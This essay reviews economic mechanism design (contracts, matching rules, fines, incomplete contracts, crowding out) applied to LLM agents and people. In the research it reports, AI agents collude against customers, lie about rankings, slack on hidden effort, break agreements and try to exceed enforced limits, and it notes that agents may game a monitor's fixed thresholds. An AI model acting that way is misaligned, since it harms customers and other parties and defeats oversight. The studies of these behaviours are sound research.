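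Suppose a simpler population in which half the agents in the registry game always cooperate and half always defect. Without the contract, cooperators at first earn 1 on average and defectors earn 2. Defectors become more common at every step, and after 50 steps cooperators make up less than 1 per cent of the population. Average earnings fall from 1.5 to almost 1. With the contract and a payment of 1.5, cooperators at first earn 1.75 on average and defectors earn 1.25. Defectors then become rarer, though their share takes 92 steps to fall below 1 per cent, and average earnings rise from 1.5 to almost 2.

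The same thing happened with the real models. Without a device, GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in most games, but it lost out to models that exploited it, and the average score fell from 0.07 to 0.02. With repeated play, mediation or contracts, the models that cooperated reliably with one another took over, and scores rose to between 0.99 and 1. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen fell from second-best earner when all six models were equally common to second-worst by the end, because its earnings had depended on partners that became rarer or on terms that the remaining models did not offer. Tewolde and colleagues did not run the calculation for reputation, because an agent's earnings there depend on a series of changing partners rather than on single match-ups.

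This is the best evidence so far for designing rules for knaves. In an unregulated market, operators copy whatever earns the most, so knaves spread by exploiting generous knights. Under a well-designed contract, the same copying spreads cooperation, and the designer doesn't need to know how many knaves there were at the start. A rule that depends on goodwill works only until the operators of generous agents notice that their competitors earn more and copy them.

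The calculation can only change the shares of six existing models, none of which was built to exploit the devices. Tewolde and colleagues leave the study of agents with special training or supporting software to future work. The starting mix could also affect the result for repeated play, as the one-quarter threshold in the simple example suggests.

### Getting truthful reports from agents

Many institutions have to allocate things like school places or jobs for newly qualified doctors without using prices. They ask participants to rank their options and use a fixed rule to match them. A knave will lie about its ranking if that gets it something better, so economists look for strategy-proof rules, under which a participant never does better by submitting a false ranking.

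Two rules for assigning school places show how a rule can remove a reason to lie. Suppose Ann prefers school X to school Y, each school has one place, X prefers Ben to Ann, and Y prefers Ann to Cal. Ben lists X first and Cal lists Y first. Under the Boston mechanism, which Boston's schools once used, each school immediately fills its place from the pupils who listed it first. If Ann truthfully lists X first, X takes Ben, Y takes Cal, and she gets neither place. If she lies and lists Y first, she gets into Y. Under deferred acceptance, schools make only provisional offers until all the applications are in. X rejects Ann, she applies to Y, and Y drops Cal to take her, so she gets into Y even though she listed X first.

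Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested five such rules on GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In each market, five agents ranked five others that stood for companies, high schools or nursery schools. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find. The researchers also let agents negotiate freely for up to 30 rounds.

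A matching is stable when no two participants would both rather have each other than their assigned partners. Deferred acceptance gave a stable result at least 86 per cent of the time in every setting, while free negotiation between randomly paired agents never did so more than 60 per cent of the time. Negotiation did better when agents could choose whom to talk to, sometimes reaching 100 per cent, but it was much less dependable than deferred acceptance.

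Agents told the truth more often than people do, according to the human experiments that Hoshino and colleagues used for comparison:

| Rule | Is truth always the best choice? | Agents reporting truthfully | People reporting truthfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | 70% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

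Random serial dictatorship puts participants in a random order and gives each their favourite among the options that remain. The human figures for this rule come from studies with different instructions, so comparisons with them are only rough. The efficiency-adjusted rule cancels some claims that block other people's choices without helping the person who holds them, which means participants can occasionally gain by lying. People told the truth more often under this rule than under ordinary deferred acceptance, contrary to theory, while the agents told the truth less often, as theory predicts.

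The models seem to have told the truth under rules other than the Boston mechanism largely because lying didn't help them. Under the Boston mechanism, the same models often lied, and those that lied mostly got the same partner or a better one. This helps to rule out honesty alone as the explanation for their high rates of truth-telling elsewhere. Some agents named the rule and its best strategy, although their instructions mentioned neither. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that designers should publish clear explanations of their rules, since future models may learn from them.

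The exception was top trading cycles, a strategy-proof rule, meaning that a lie can never help. Each applicant points to its favourite school, and each school points to the applicant with the highest priority there. Applicants in any closed loop are assigned to the schools they point to, and the process repeats with those who are left. Gemini's truth-telling rate mostly fell between 70 and 90 per cent, below its rate under the efficiency-adjusted rule, which does reward some lies. GPT-5.2 was more truthful under top trading cycles than under the efficiency-adjusted rule, but less so than under deferred acceptance. Hoshino and colleagues suspect that the agents misunderstood the complicated procedure or reasoned their way into pointless tricks. GPT-5.2 also lied more when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools, even though the underlying problem was identical. Designers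 therefore need more than a proof that lying cannot help, and should prefer a rule simple enough for the agents to see why it cannot.

### A governance graph with fines

Contracts and matching rules make good conduct the best choice from the start. An institution can also watch for bad conduct and punish it. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this with a public "governance graph". Its nodes are the standings an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and its arrows show which events move an agent from one standing to another. A monitor called the Oracle compares the public record of agents' actions with the published rules, and a Controller carries out the sanctions. Agents can also earn back good standing.

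Pierucci and colleagues start from the premise that a knave has no reason to break a rule if the sanction outweighs anything it could gain. They argue that people also obey rules out of guilt or concern for their reputations, and that AI agents may have no reliable equivalent, so an institution for agents has to depend on formal sanctions alone. Affonso's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated in the last round of a game suggests that this is too pessimistic about some models. But a prompt can remove that habit, and a fine doesn't depend on it.

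Since monitors miss some offences, the sanction has to be larger than the gain. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) give the condition in a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI*:

p × S ≥ gain from breaking the rule

where p is the chance that an offence leads to a sanction and S is what the sanction costs the offender. In the registry game the gain is 1, so a monitor that catches a quarter of defectors needs a fine of at least 4. The fine of 1.5 in the earlier example of audits would deter knaves only if the audits caught at least two-thirds of them.

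The companion paper tests the governance graph on collusion, where agents cooperate with each other at their customers' expense. Two firms each choose how much of two products to make, and the price of a product falls as total output rises. The firms cannot communicate, but they can keep both prices high if each leaves one product to the other. GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the firms, sometimes against a copy of themselves and sometimes against one another. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared 90 runs without rules, 90 with a written ban on collusion in the prompt, and 90 with the governance graph.

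Under the graph, an ordinary program looked for signs of collusion using fixed thresholds, so agents could not persuade it to drop a finding. A firm first received a warning, and repeated offences brought fines of 35, 75 and finally 100 per cent of the round's profits. As a last resort, the firm was suspended and could produce nothing. After two rounds of better conduct, a firm earned a credit it could spend to lower its next fine. Each round, the agents read a notice of their current standing.

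| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion, from 0 to 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |

The written ban had almost no effect overall, and collusion between two GPT-5 Mini firms was worse with the ban than without it. The graph reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, but this took 427 fines and 303 warnings over the 90 runs, and only nine runs had no sanctions. If the agents had worked out in advance that collusion was unprofitable, there would have been few fines. They seem to have learned from punishment or treated some fines as a business expense.

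Whether customers were better off is less clear. The program detected collusion by measuring how concentrated each product's sales were and how far each firm specialised, and the researchers scored the result with the same two measures. A firm could therefore escape the fines and improve the score by making a little more of its rival's product, even if prices hardly changed. Total profits fell by about 16 per cent, but some of that was the fines. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and they tested only markets with two firms.

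The collusion experiment also shows a danger in the four devices from *CoopEval*. Two sellers could sign a contract that fines either of them for lowering its price, and it would work as well for them as the registry contract does for its users. Tewolde and colleagues warn that their results could help agents to collude. Before supplying any of these devices, a platform has to decide whose cooperation it wants and whom that cooperation might harm.

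### Where each device breaks

Repeated play doesn't sustain cooperation when partners change. An operator may create an agent for a single purchase and delete it an hour later, so the agent's chance of meeting the same seller again could be close to zero, far below the one-half that the registry game requires. Reputation is the usual remedy, but in *CoopEval* the average score fell from 0.59 with fixed partners to 0.32 at best with varying partners.

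Reputation also requires that agents cannot easily change identity. If agents treat newcomers as honest until they cheat, a knave that takes a new name after each meeting earns 3 every time, while an honest agent earns 2. If agents distrust newcomers instead, honest newcomers earn 1 until they build a record, and they may never get the chance to build one. A platform can make a new name cost more than the 1 unit a knave gains by cheating. It can also attach an agent's record to its operator, as Törnberg recommends. The governance graph has the same weakness, because a suspended agent may come back under another name. The two firms in the collusion experiment could not change names, so the experiment does not show how well the graph would handle this.

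A mediator has to carry out the plan it announced. In *CoopEval*, software applied the plan from a fixed table, so cheating was impossible. A company acting as mediator could secretly favour one client by defecting for it and cooperating for the other, which would give the favoured client 3 and the other 0. If B delegates, A should do the same only if it thinks its chance of being the victim is below one-half, because delegating then gets it more on average than the 1 it would get by defecting on its own behalf. A mediator holds an office, so a platform should audit it as closely as it audits judges and monitors.

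Contracts need a form of payment that both agents value. Some things lose value when they change hands, such as an object with sentimental value, an example from Tewolde and colleagues. Payment is a more serious problem when the harm falls on someone outside the contract. If a hospital's scheduling agent takes an appointment that another hospital's patient needed, a payment between the hospitals does not treat the patient. An agent also needs its operator's permission to spend money, and a small budget limits the penalty it can credibly promise to pay.

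The contracts in *CoopEval* were also easier to write and enforce than many real ones, because each game had a short list of possible actions and the software that collected the payments could detect exactly which one an agent had chosen. A contract for a software repair or a research report has to deal with unobserved effort and unforeseen situations.

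## Where enforceable rules run out

A contract for a software repair can require the program to run again by Friday, and an automatic test can confirm that it does. But the test doesn't show whether the agent fixed the cause of the fault or only hid the symptom. Economists call a contract incomplete if it cannot distinguish between some situations that call for different actions. Le Grand's doubt that performance pay could be free of loopholes was about this kind of incompleteness.

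### The coal mine and the prison

In 1983, the economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart asked why one firm would buy another instead of signing a contract with it. Real contracts leave things out, so somebody has to decide what happens in the cases they don't cover. Grossman and Hart concluded that owning an asset means having the right to make those decisions.

Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, gives the example of a power plant that moves next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for coal. Ten years later the plant needs low-ash coal, which costs the mine more to produce. The contract doesn't mention ash, so the mine can supply high-ash coal or charge a high price for low-ash coal, and the plant has no cheap alternative. A plant owner who foresees this may decide not to move next to the mine, even though the move would have saved on transport.

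The plant can protect itself by buying the mine, since an owner can order clean coal and replace a manager who refuses. But a manager who no longer owns the mine has less reason to look for improvements, because the new owner can take part of the gain. Companies that use AI agents can similarly hire another company's agent or run their own. Ownership may work better here than with mine managers, because operators can easily change their own agents. Ownership doesn't help when the agents have to represent opposing sides, such as a buyer and a seller.

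Some gaps in contracts do more damage than others. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny studied American governments' contracts with private prison companies. These covered food, hygiene, health care and education in some detail, but left guards' use of force and the quality of the staff largely open. A company could therefore save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards without breaking its contract. The economists cite evidence of more violence in private prisons. They thought private contracts made sense for rubbish collection, but found the case for them weak in maximum-security prisons.

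*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, 2018) compares a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour, to an incomplete contract. Designers cannot anticipate every situation, so the formula will sometimes reward the wrong thing. People rely on a wider social structure to fill the gaps in their contracts, and the paper proposes research on AI that could fill the gaps in its reward function the same way.

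### Why the gaps are there

*On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) lists three reasons contracts may be incomplete. Writing every case into the contract may cost too much, the parties may be unable to foresee or describe some cases, or the court that enforces the contract may be unable to establish what happened.

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) cites economists who speculate that AI agents will sharply reduce the cost of reaching agreements tailored to each deal. It introduces a test in which self-interested agents negotiate contracts in forms ranging from ordinary language to code.

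Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that being unable to describe some cases in advance matters less than it seems, as long as the parties can estimate how well off they may end up. The contract must then get them to report honestly, once the good exists, what it is worth or what it cost.

Maskin shows how a fine can get a buyer to tell the truth. Suppose a finished program is worth 10 to a buyer, who claims it is worth only 6 to pay less. The seller may challenge the claim. The buyer then pays the seller a fine of 20 and chooses between buying the program for 8 and getting nothing. A buyer who valued it at 6 would take nothing, but this buyer gains 2 by buying, which exposes the lie. If the buyer takes nothing, the seller pays 40 to an outsider for a false challenge. Sellers therefore challenge only liars, and buyers do best to be honest.

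Maskin and Tirole say that most economic models of incomplete contracts meet the conditions for this result. In *Incomplete Contracts*, Tirole (1999) also sees a tension in those models, which assume both that the parties are rational and that transaction costs limit what they can write down. Hart replied that in eighteen years he had never come across a contract of this type, and he took this as a sign that people are not fully rational. Software agents might follow such a procedure better than people do. But some agents lied needlessly under top trading cycles, which suggests that a complicated rule can fail even when honesty is the best strategy.

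Hidden effort is harder to deal with. Maskin's procedure works because both parties know the value and the cost, even though the court doesn't. Maskin concedes that if results depend partly on chance and nobody can verify what each party invested, the parties will usually fall short of the best outcome, no matter how well they can describe the future.

Hart's later work with John Moore starts from this gap. They assume that a party can always do less than its best without breaking the contract, which they call shading, and that it will shade if it feels badly treated. Hart tested this in a laboratory experiment with Ernst Fehr and Christian Zehnder. Buyers chose between a fixed price of about 10 and a flexible contract that let them set the price later, from about 10 to 16. Buyers earned more with fixed prices, although the flexible contract should have been the better choice because it allowed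 a sale even if the seller's cost rose to 16. Sellers often shaded under flexible contracts when their costs were low, despite losing a little money by doing so, and they rarely shaded under fixed prices.

A knave wouldn't pay to punish somebody. It would slack whenever slacking saved it something and nobody could prove it.

### States that share a cell

In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang and colleagues formalize these gaps in a theorem about AI agents. They sort every possible state of the world into cells. Two states belong to the same cell if the contract cannot distinguish them, so its payments and penalties must be the same in both. A cell is incontractible if no single combination of actions gives the highest total payoff in all of its states.

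Suppose that company B's agent repairs faults for company A. Some faults are trivial and others are signs of a security hole, and B's agent finds out which when it opens the code. Whoever enforces the contract can check whether the agent made a quick patch or a thorough repair, but not what kind of fault it was. A quick patch costs B 1 and a thorough repair costs 4. The table shows the value to A minus the cost to B:

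| | Quick patch | Thorough repair |
|---|---|---|
| **Trivial fault** | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 4 = 2 |
| **Security hole** | 0 − 1 = −1 | 12 − 4 = 8 |

If one fault in ten is a security hole, choosing the right repair each time yields 5.3 on average. A contract that always requires a quick patch yields 4.4, and one that always requires a thorough repair yields 2.6. Extra pay for thorough repairs doesn't help, because a selfish agent will make every repair thorough if the premium is above 3 and make only quick patches if it is below 3. The agent might choose the right repair at exactly 3, but only because it is indifferent between the two.

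Huang and colleagues define the cooperation gap as the best possible total minus the most that selfish agents can reach in equilibrium, averaged over all states. In the example, the gap is at least 0.9 unless the premium is exactly 3, which is unlikely.

The theorem covers contracts with strict incontractibility, meaning that in some states that occur with positive probability, none of the best outcomes is a Nash equilibrium under the contract. In those states, selfish agents do strictly worse in total than the best outcome, and in the other states they can at most match it, so their average total is below the best possible average. The average gap is at least the probability of the rarest state multiplied by the smallest loss that a wrong action can cause, which in the example is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

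A prosocial agent can close the gap because it takes into account what it knows about the state. When B's agent finds a security hole, a thorough repair costs it 3 more and raises the total by 9, so it will choose that repair if λ is above one-third. When the fault is trivial, a quick patch is better both for B and in total. For any finite game, Huang and colleagues compare the agent's gain from each possible departure from the best outcome, in every state, with the loss to the total. If every departure lowers the total, a high enough finite λ makes the best outcome an equilibrium in every state.

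Payment can reduce the goodwill this requires. If A pays a premium of 2.5 for thorough repairs, fixing a security hole properly costs B's agent only 0.5 more than patching it. A λ of one-eighteenth is then enough, and the agent still has no reason to be thorough about trivial faults. But no value of λ helps if the agent cannot recognise a security hole, because even a perfect knight would then choose the quick patch every time.

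Huang and colleagues also prove that raising λ never destroys an equilibrium that is already the best outcome, since no agent can benefit itself or raise the total by departing from it. They note that other researchers have found altruism harmful in some congestion games, such as choosing a route through traffic, where no action is cooperative in itself.

### Two firms that can hide low effort

Huang and colleagues' main example is two firms whose agents build software together. Each agent can cooperate or openly defect, and can also put in high or low effort, which the contract cannot detect. They give a formula that adds hidden effort to a Prisoner's Dilemma. Applied to the registry payoffs, multiplied by 12 to avoid fractions, it gives these results when both agents cooperate:

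| | B works hard | B slacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A works hard** | 22, 22 | 19, 24 |
| **A slacks** | 24, 19 | 18, 18 |

Without a contract, both agents defect and earn 10 each. An agent that defects against a hard-working partner can earn 34 and leave the partner with −2.

A contract can rule out open defection but not slacking. If B works hard, A gains 2 by slacking, so the best outcome of 22 each isn't an equilibrium. Huang and colleagues compare the remaining problem to a Prisoner's Dilemma, but with these payoffs it is milder, because if B slacks, A does better to work hard, earning 19 instead of 18. In the stable outcomes, one agent works hard and the other slacks, for a total of 43, compared with 44 at best and 20 if both defect. The contract therefore recovers almost all of what defection would lose.

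Two selfish copies of the same model may find it hard to settle which of them will slack. If both use the same strategy, the only equilibrium is for each to work hard one-third of the time. Both then work hard in only one game out of nine, but they still earn 40 on average, about a tenth less than the best outcome would earn them.

Slacking is also harder to prevent through goodwill than defection is. Slacking gains an agent 2 and lowers the total by only 1, so λ has to be above 2 to prevent it. In the original registry game, a λ just above 1 was enough.

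The contract and goodwill protect against different things. When a knight with a high λ meets a knave under the contract, the knight earns 19 and the knave earns 24. Without the contract, the knight would earn −2 and the knave would earn 34.

### How common such states are

The theorem proves less than it seems to, because it assumes strict incontractibility, which already means that in some states the best outcome is not an equilibrium. That assumption is almost the conclusion itself. Huang and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that no "realistic" mechanism can remove the loss, and in the abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, that no "common" mechanism can. The argument depends on how often real contracts have strict incontractibility.

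Enforceable rules can fail to secure the best outcome in two familiar situations. In the first, an agent can gain by departing from that outcome without changing anything the enforcer can prove. Any payment is then the same whether or not the agent departs, so only its private gain matters. In the second, payments are limited. If an agent can gain 2 by slacking and the contract can cost it at most 1, it will slack even if the enforcer sees everything.

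Huang and colleagues accept that their result fails if payments are unlimited and depend on the right outcome. In the software example, the payments need not be large. Suppose effort cannot be measured but the quality of the finished software can, and an outsider collects a fine of 3 from each firm whenever the software is worse than the two firms would have produced by working hard. If B works hard, A earns 22 by working hard and 21 by slacking. If B slacks, A earns 16 by working hard and 15 by slacking. The fine therefore makes working hard A's best choice whatever B does.

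*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) introduced the idea of fining a whole team when its work falls short. Somebody outside the team has to run the scheme, because sharing the fine among the members would weaken the incentive. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that the scheme doesn't generally work if the members dislike risk. It is also unfair to a hard worker, who pays for a partner's slacking. A platform could still use it for software that has to pass a demanding test, but it would be hard to apply to a research report whose errors may take years to appear.

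Rules for knaves can work even against deliberate attack where an enforcer can verify everything that matters. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* simulated a market of 18 selfish agents, each of whom needed three goods but could produce only one. Of the eight sets of rules tested, mediation held up best as up to 16 saboteurs joined the market. The strongest of six specially written attacks reduced honest agents' earnings by 13.3 per cent, but the market never collapsed. Every unit of a good was identical, so a trader could refuse to deliver goods but could not deliver shoddy ones. Trades in storage or computing time resemble this market more than trades in repairs or research do.

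### Agents that negotiate contracts

Huang and colleagues tested the theory on five models: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4 31B. They wrote 30 scenarios for each game, many about AI safety. In one scenario, two companies that rent out AI models must decide whether to enforce safeguards against criminal use, and outsiders cannot see how much work either puts into them. Agents saw all the payoffs and chose once, at the same time. Prompts told some agents to maximise their own payoff, told others to maximise the group's total, and gave the rest no motive.

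In one condition the agents had no contract. In another, they negotiated an agreement over at most five turns, knowing that nobody would enforce it. In the last, they knew that the agreement would be binding, and a separate model turned it into a program that could change an agent's action, fine it or transfer points. The program could not detect effort. The table shows how often games in the Prisoner's Dilemma with hidden effort ended in the best joint outcome, averaged over the five models:

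| | Selfish | No motive given | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No contract** | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| **Unenforced agreement** | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| **Enforced code contract** | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

Selfish agents with code contracts cooperated 82 per cent of the time but earned only 63 per cent as much as prosocial agents without a contract. When Huang and colleagues removed hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under code contracts fell from about 60 percentage points to 16, a gap that was not statistically significant. This supports their view that hidden effort caused most of the loss.

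The prosocial column is less surprising, because the agents were told to maximise the total and were given a list of the actions that would do so. Their near-perfect scores show that the models can follow such an instruction even where a contract cannot make a selfish agent behave the same way.

### Why enforcement added so little

Agents without an assigned motive did about as well with an unenforced agreement as with an enforced one, partly because enforcement could stop open defection but not slacking. Once two agents had decided to cooperate, a code contract made little difference.

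The prompt for unenforced agreements also told agents to honour their commitment and follow the agreed terms, so an agent with no other goal may simply have obeyed. Selfish agents, whose goal conflicted with that instruction, mostly ignored it, like the fishermen in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*. Their compliance rate was 10 per cent, all of it from GPT-5.4 mini.

Describing the same contract as enforced did reduce breaches in a smaller test. Huang and colleagues gave Grok 4.1 Fast, the only model tested, a fixed agreement to cooperate in games without hidden effort. The model broke the agreement in 4 per cent of cases when the prompt described the agreement as enforced and in 27 per cent when the prompt described it as unenforced.

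Enforcement therefore mainly protects against knaves. Suppose agents always meet their own type, and some pairs are selfish while the rest have no assigned motive. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, enforcement adds 28.5 points for selfish pairs and subtracts 1.4 for the others, so it is better on average once more than about 5 per cent of pairs are selfish. In the Stag Hunt with hidden effort, agents without a motive reached the best outcome 94 per cent of the time with an unenforced agreement and 82 per cent with an enforced one. Enforcement would then be worthwhile only if more than about 44 per cent of pairs were selfish. Both thresholds are very uncertain because the margins of error are wide, and neither includes the cost of running the enforcement.

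### Five agents and a lake

Huang and colleagues also ran 900 simulations of a fishery, based on GovSim. The set-up is close to Rehm's. The fish left after each harvest double, so from a full lake of 100 tons the five agents can take 50 tons a month, or 600 tons over 12 months. If the stock drops below 5 tons, it never recovers. In a second version, the growth rate varied at random. The agents could adopt a rule if three of the five voted for it, and in some runs a program enforced the rule by reducing excessive catches to the limit.

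Replacing five selfish agents with five prosocial ones raised the total catch by about 120 tons on average and kept the lake alive for four more months. An unenforced agreement raised the catch by about 30 tons, while enforced contracts didn't raise it. With steady growth, groups with enforced contracts caught about 28 tons less than groups with no contract, although the lake lasted longer.

The agents knew how fast the fish grew, so they could have written an ideal rule for the steady lake, but they set limits far below what it could supply. Selfish agents took 84 per cent of the sustainable catch without a contract and only 65 per cent with an enforced one. In a separate test, Huang and colleagues imposed a limit of 3 tons each, which would bring in only 180 of the possible 600 tons over a year.

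Cautious limits make sense when a lake is nearly empty, but the agents rarely revised them once it had recovered. When a contract was provably inefficient, they renegotiated in only 12.2 per cent of rounds. One group of Grok agents agreed to catch 6 tons each the next month from a lake of 70 tons, and to gradually raise that to 10 tons each later. But the program written to carry out the agreement fixed the catch at 6 tons every month until the group replaced it. If they kept the program, the lake would be full again after two months, and the group would then take 30 tons a month instead of 50. Huang and colleagues did not measure how faithfully the programs carried out the agreements, though they thought the models were generally good at translating agreements into programs.

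A better-drafted contract would have solved these problems, so they are not evidence for the theorem. They suggest that real contracts between agents may fall short of the best possible ones by even more than the theorem requires.

Selfish agents tried to take more than the rule allowed in 28.2 per cent of rounds under enforced contracts and 38.7 per cent under unenforced ones. The program blocked the excess, so these attempts did little harm in the lake. Such attempts would matter in a task where the program could check only part of what an agent did.

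### How prosocial the models are by default

Huang and colleagues estimated λ for each model from how it played the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt without a contract, an assigned motive or hidden effort. They assumed that a model chooses the action with the higher V more often, but not always, and found the λ that best fitted its choices. The estimate was 0.11 for GPT-5.4, with a margin of error that included zero, and zero for GPT-5.4 mini, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemma 4. For GPT-4o, the only one of the five that was not a reasoning model, it was at least 4.1. This fits the 2025 findings that reasoning reduces cooperation in one-round games.

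Huang and colleagues conclude that four of the five models would need deliberate changes to close the cooperation gap. But after an unenforced agreement, with no motive given, the same four models reached the best outcome 59 to 100 per cent of the time. An agent with a λ of zero would have broken the agreement or slacked. Either their λ rose when they made an agreement, or they kept to it for a reason that λ doesn't measure, such as a tendency to do what the prompt says they have promised. A habit of keeping promises in spirit might therefore produce much of the cooperation that Huang and colleagues attribute to concern for the total.

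They also recommend that developers build agents to be intrinsically prosocial, which goes beyond the experiment, where a line in the prompt made agents prosocial. They suggest training or changes to a model's internal calculations as more lasting methods, but leave both to future work. They designed their games so that the highest total was fair to everyone. In other games, an agent that cares only about the total would prefer an outcome of 0 for one side and 5 for the other to one of 2 each.

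The most serious limit is that knights are easy to exploit. Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can cause collapse, and that it gains more than the others when no other agent is exploiting them. If four knights take 10 tons each from a full lake, 60 tons remain, and a knave that takes more than 55 of them destroys the fishery. Huang and colleagues suggest that agents might inspect one another's code for prosociality before they cooperate. An enforced limit of 10 tons each would stop the knave without code inspection, and would not reduce the knights' catch while the lake stayed full.

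## How payment and control can weaken goodwill in people

The case for an enforced catch limit assumes that the limit won't make the knights less considerate. Critics of Hume's maxim doubt this, arguing that people who live under rules made for knaves start to behave like knaves.

In *The Gift Relationship*, Richard Titmuss compared Britain's unpaid blood donors with a partly commercial system in the United States and argued that payment drove out the wish to give. *Social preferences and public economics* (Bowles and Hwang, 2008) cites a later experiment that supported this for women but not for men.

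The Swiss economist Bruno Frey extended the argument to constitutions in *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues* (1997). Laws that express distrust may destroy the goodwill of citizens and politicians towards the state, so a constitution must deter exploitation while still conveying trust. Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) add that the usual case for strict constitutions, which rests on the disproportionate harm that the worst people do, leaves out this effect. Brennan and Buchanan's argument about unequal losses is an example. In the earlier example of ten officials, one had misconduct of 10 and did harm of 100, while the other nine behaved perfectly. A strict rule that cut the bad official's misconduct to 5 would reduce that harm to 25. But if the rule also led the other nine to misbehave at level 3, they would add harm of 81, and the total would rise to 106.

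Hume and Adam Smith knew that people have moral motives but, according to Bowles and Hwang, assumed that a fine or a payment would add to those motives without changing them. When that assumption fails, economists call the effect crowding out if the incentive weakens goodwill and crowding in if it strengthens it.

### A fine for late parents

Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in the Israeli city of Haifa for 20 weeks. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, then less than 3 dollars, for arriving more than ten minutes late. They dropped the fine at the start of week 17. The table gives the average number of late pickups per centre each week, calculated from the published figures:

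| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, with the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Six centres with the fine** | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| **Four centres without it** | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Many writers treat Gneezy and Rustichini's day-care study as the standard example of crowding out, but the paper's main explanation doesn't involve goodwill. The parents' contract was incomplete because it gave the closing time but didn't cover lateness. Parents could imagine that a centre would eventually expel a child who was picked up late too often. Once the owner announced a fine, they had reason to believe that nothing worse would happen. The parents tested this by coming late more often over three or four weeks, and they remembered what they had learned when the fine ended. A population of knaves would have reacted in the same way. Gneezy and Rustichini also accept that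 a very large fine would have reduced lateness.

Later evidence is mixed. Researchers asked online respondents how they would act in the day-care case and in a similar choice about reporting income for tax. In their answers, fines reduced both lateness and cheating. Respondents went back to their original answers once the fines ended, with very little sign of crowding out. Such surveys record only what people expect to do, so they weaken the Haifa result without refuting it.

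In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid subjects upfront under a contract to do a real task. Subjects who broke the contract kept the money but left a partner with extra work. The contract carried either no penalty, a small penalty or a penalty proportional to the extra work, and any penalty was paid to the partner. Average performance was the same in all three cases.

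The average combined two opposite reactions to the fine. Subjects who had scored as selfish on a test of how much they valued other people's payoffs worked more when they faced a fine, while prosocial subjects worked less. In a fourth version, the fine went to the experimenter, so nobody could see it as compensation to the partner, and the prosocial subjects kept their contracts more often. Contracts like the one in the registry game make a defector pay its victim, which is the arrangement that weakened goodwill in this experiment.

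It is less clear that wording matters. In experiments where people could take money but faced a penalty for doing so, calling the penalty a fee stopped more of them than calling it a fine, and goodwill fell about equally under both names.

### Measuring the loss

*Optimal Incentives with State-Dependent Preferences* (Hwang and Bowles, 2014) describes an experiment by Irlenbusch and Ruchala in which participants contributed to a common project and, in some versions, the largest contributor won a bonus. Without a bonus, a selfish participant would have earned the most by contributing 25 units, but the average contribution was 37. With a high bonus, the selfish choice rose to 50 and the average to 53. The amount contributed beyond the selfish choice, a rough measure of goodwill, therefore fell from 12 units to 3. A low bonus made no significant difference.

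In a 2012 review of the evidence, Samuel Bowles and Sandra Polanía-Reyes used these results to separate two kinds of loss. They estimated that the presence of a bonus, whatever its size, removed 21 per cent of what goodwill had added. Each unit of bonus then raised contributions by 0.31 units, instead of the 0.42 expected had goodwill stayed the same. On these figures, any bonus below about 8 units would have lowered contributions. The estimate rests on only two sizes of bonus and assumes that contributions change in a straight line between them.

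Heyman and Ariely asked people how willing they would be to help a stranger load a sofa into a van. A small payment made them much less willing than no payment, and a moderate one made them more willing. This is the reverse of Le Grand's payment curve, in which a small payment helps and a moderate one does harm. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that the mere presence of money reduced willingness in this experiment by 27 per cent.

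Payments and fines can also strengthen goodwill. Frey's survey of laboratory and field studies found compelling evidence that incentives can weaken goodwill, which is called crowding out, and that they can strengthen it, which is called crowding in. For example, some people contribute as long as others do, and an incentive can reassure them that the others will.

### Why goodwill weakens

Offering money can change what people think they are doing. Someone who would help a stranger move a sofa as a favour may see it as a badly paid job once the stranger offers a small sum. Bowles and Hwang add that rewards may weaken people's sense that they are acting by choice, and that a generous act is weaker evidence of good character when someone has paid for it.

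Control can also offend people because it implies distrust. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld let one player decide how much effort to make on another's behalf, after the other had either set a minimum or left the choice free. Average effort was lower with the minimum, which Falk and Kosfeld attributed to players who felt mistrusted. The experiment is better evidence of crowding out than the day-care fine, because a knave would never do less when a minimum applied. Later experiments in which the players had an informal agreement reproduced the effect, but it disappeared when the minimum bound both players. A rule-maker may therefore lose less goodwill by accepting the same restrictions as everybody else.

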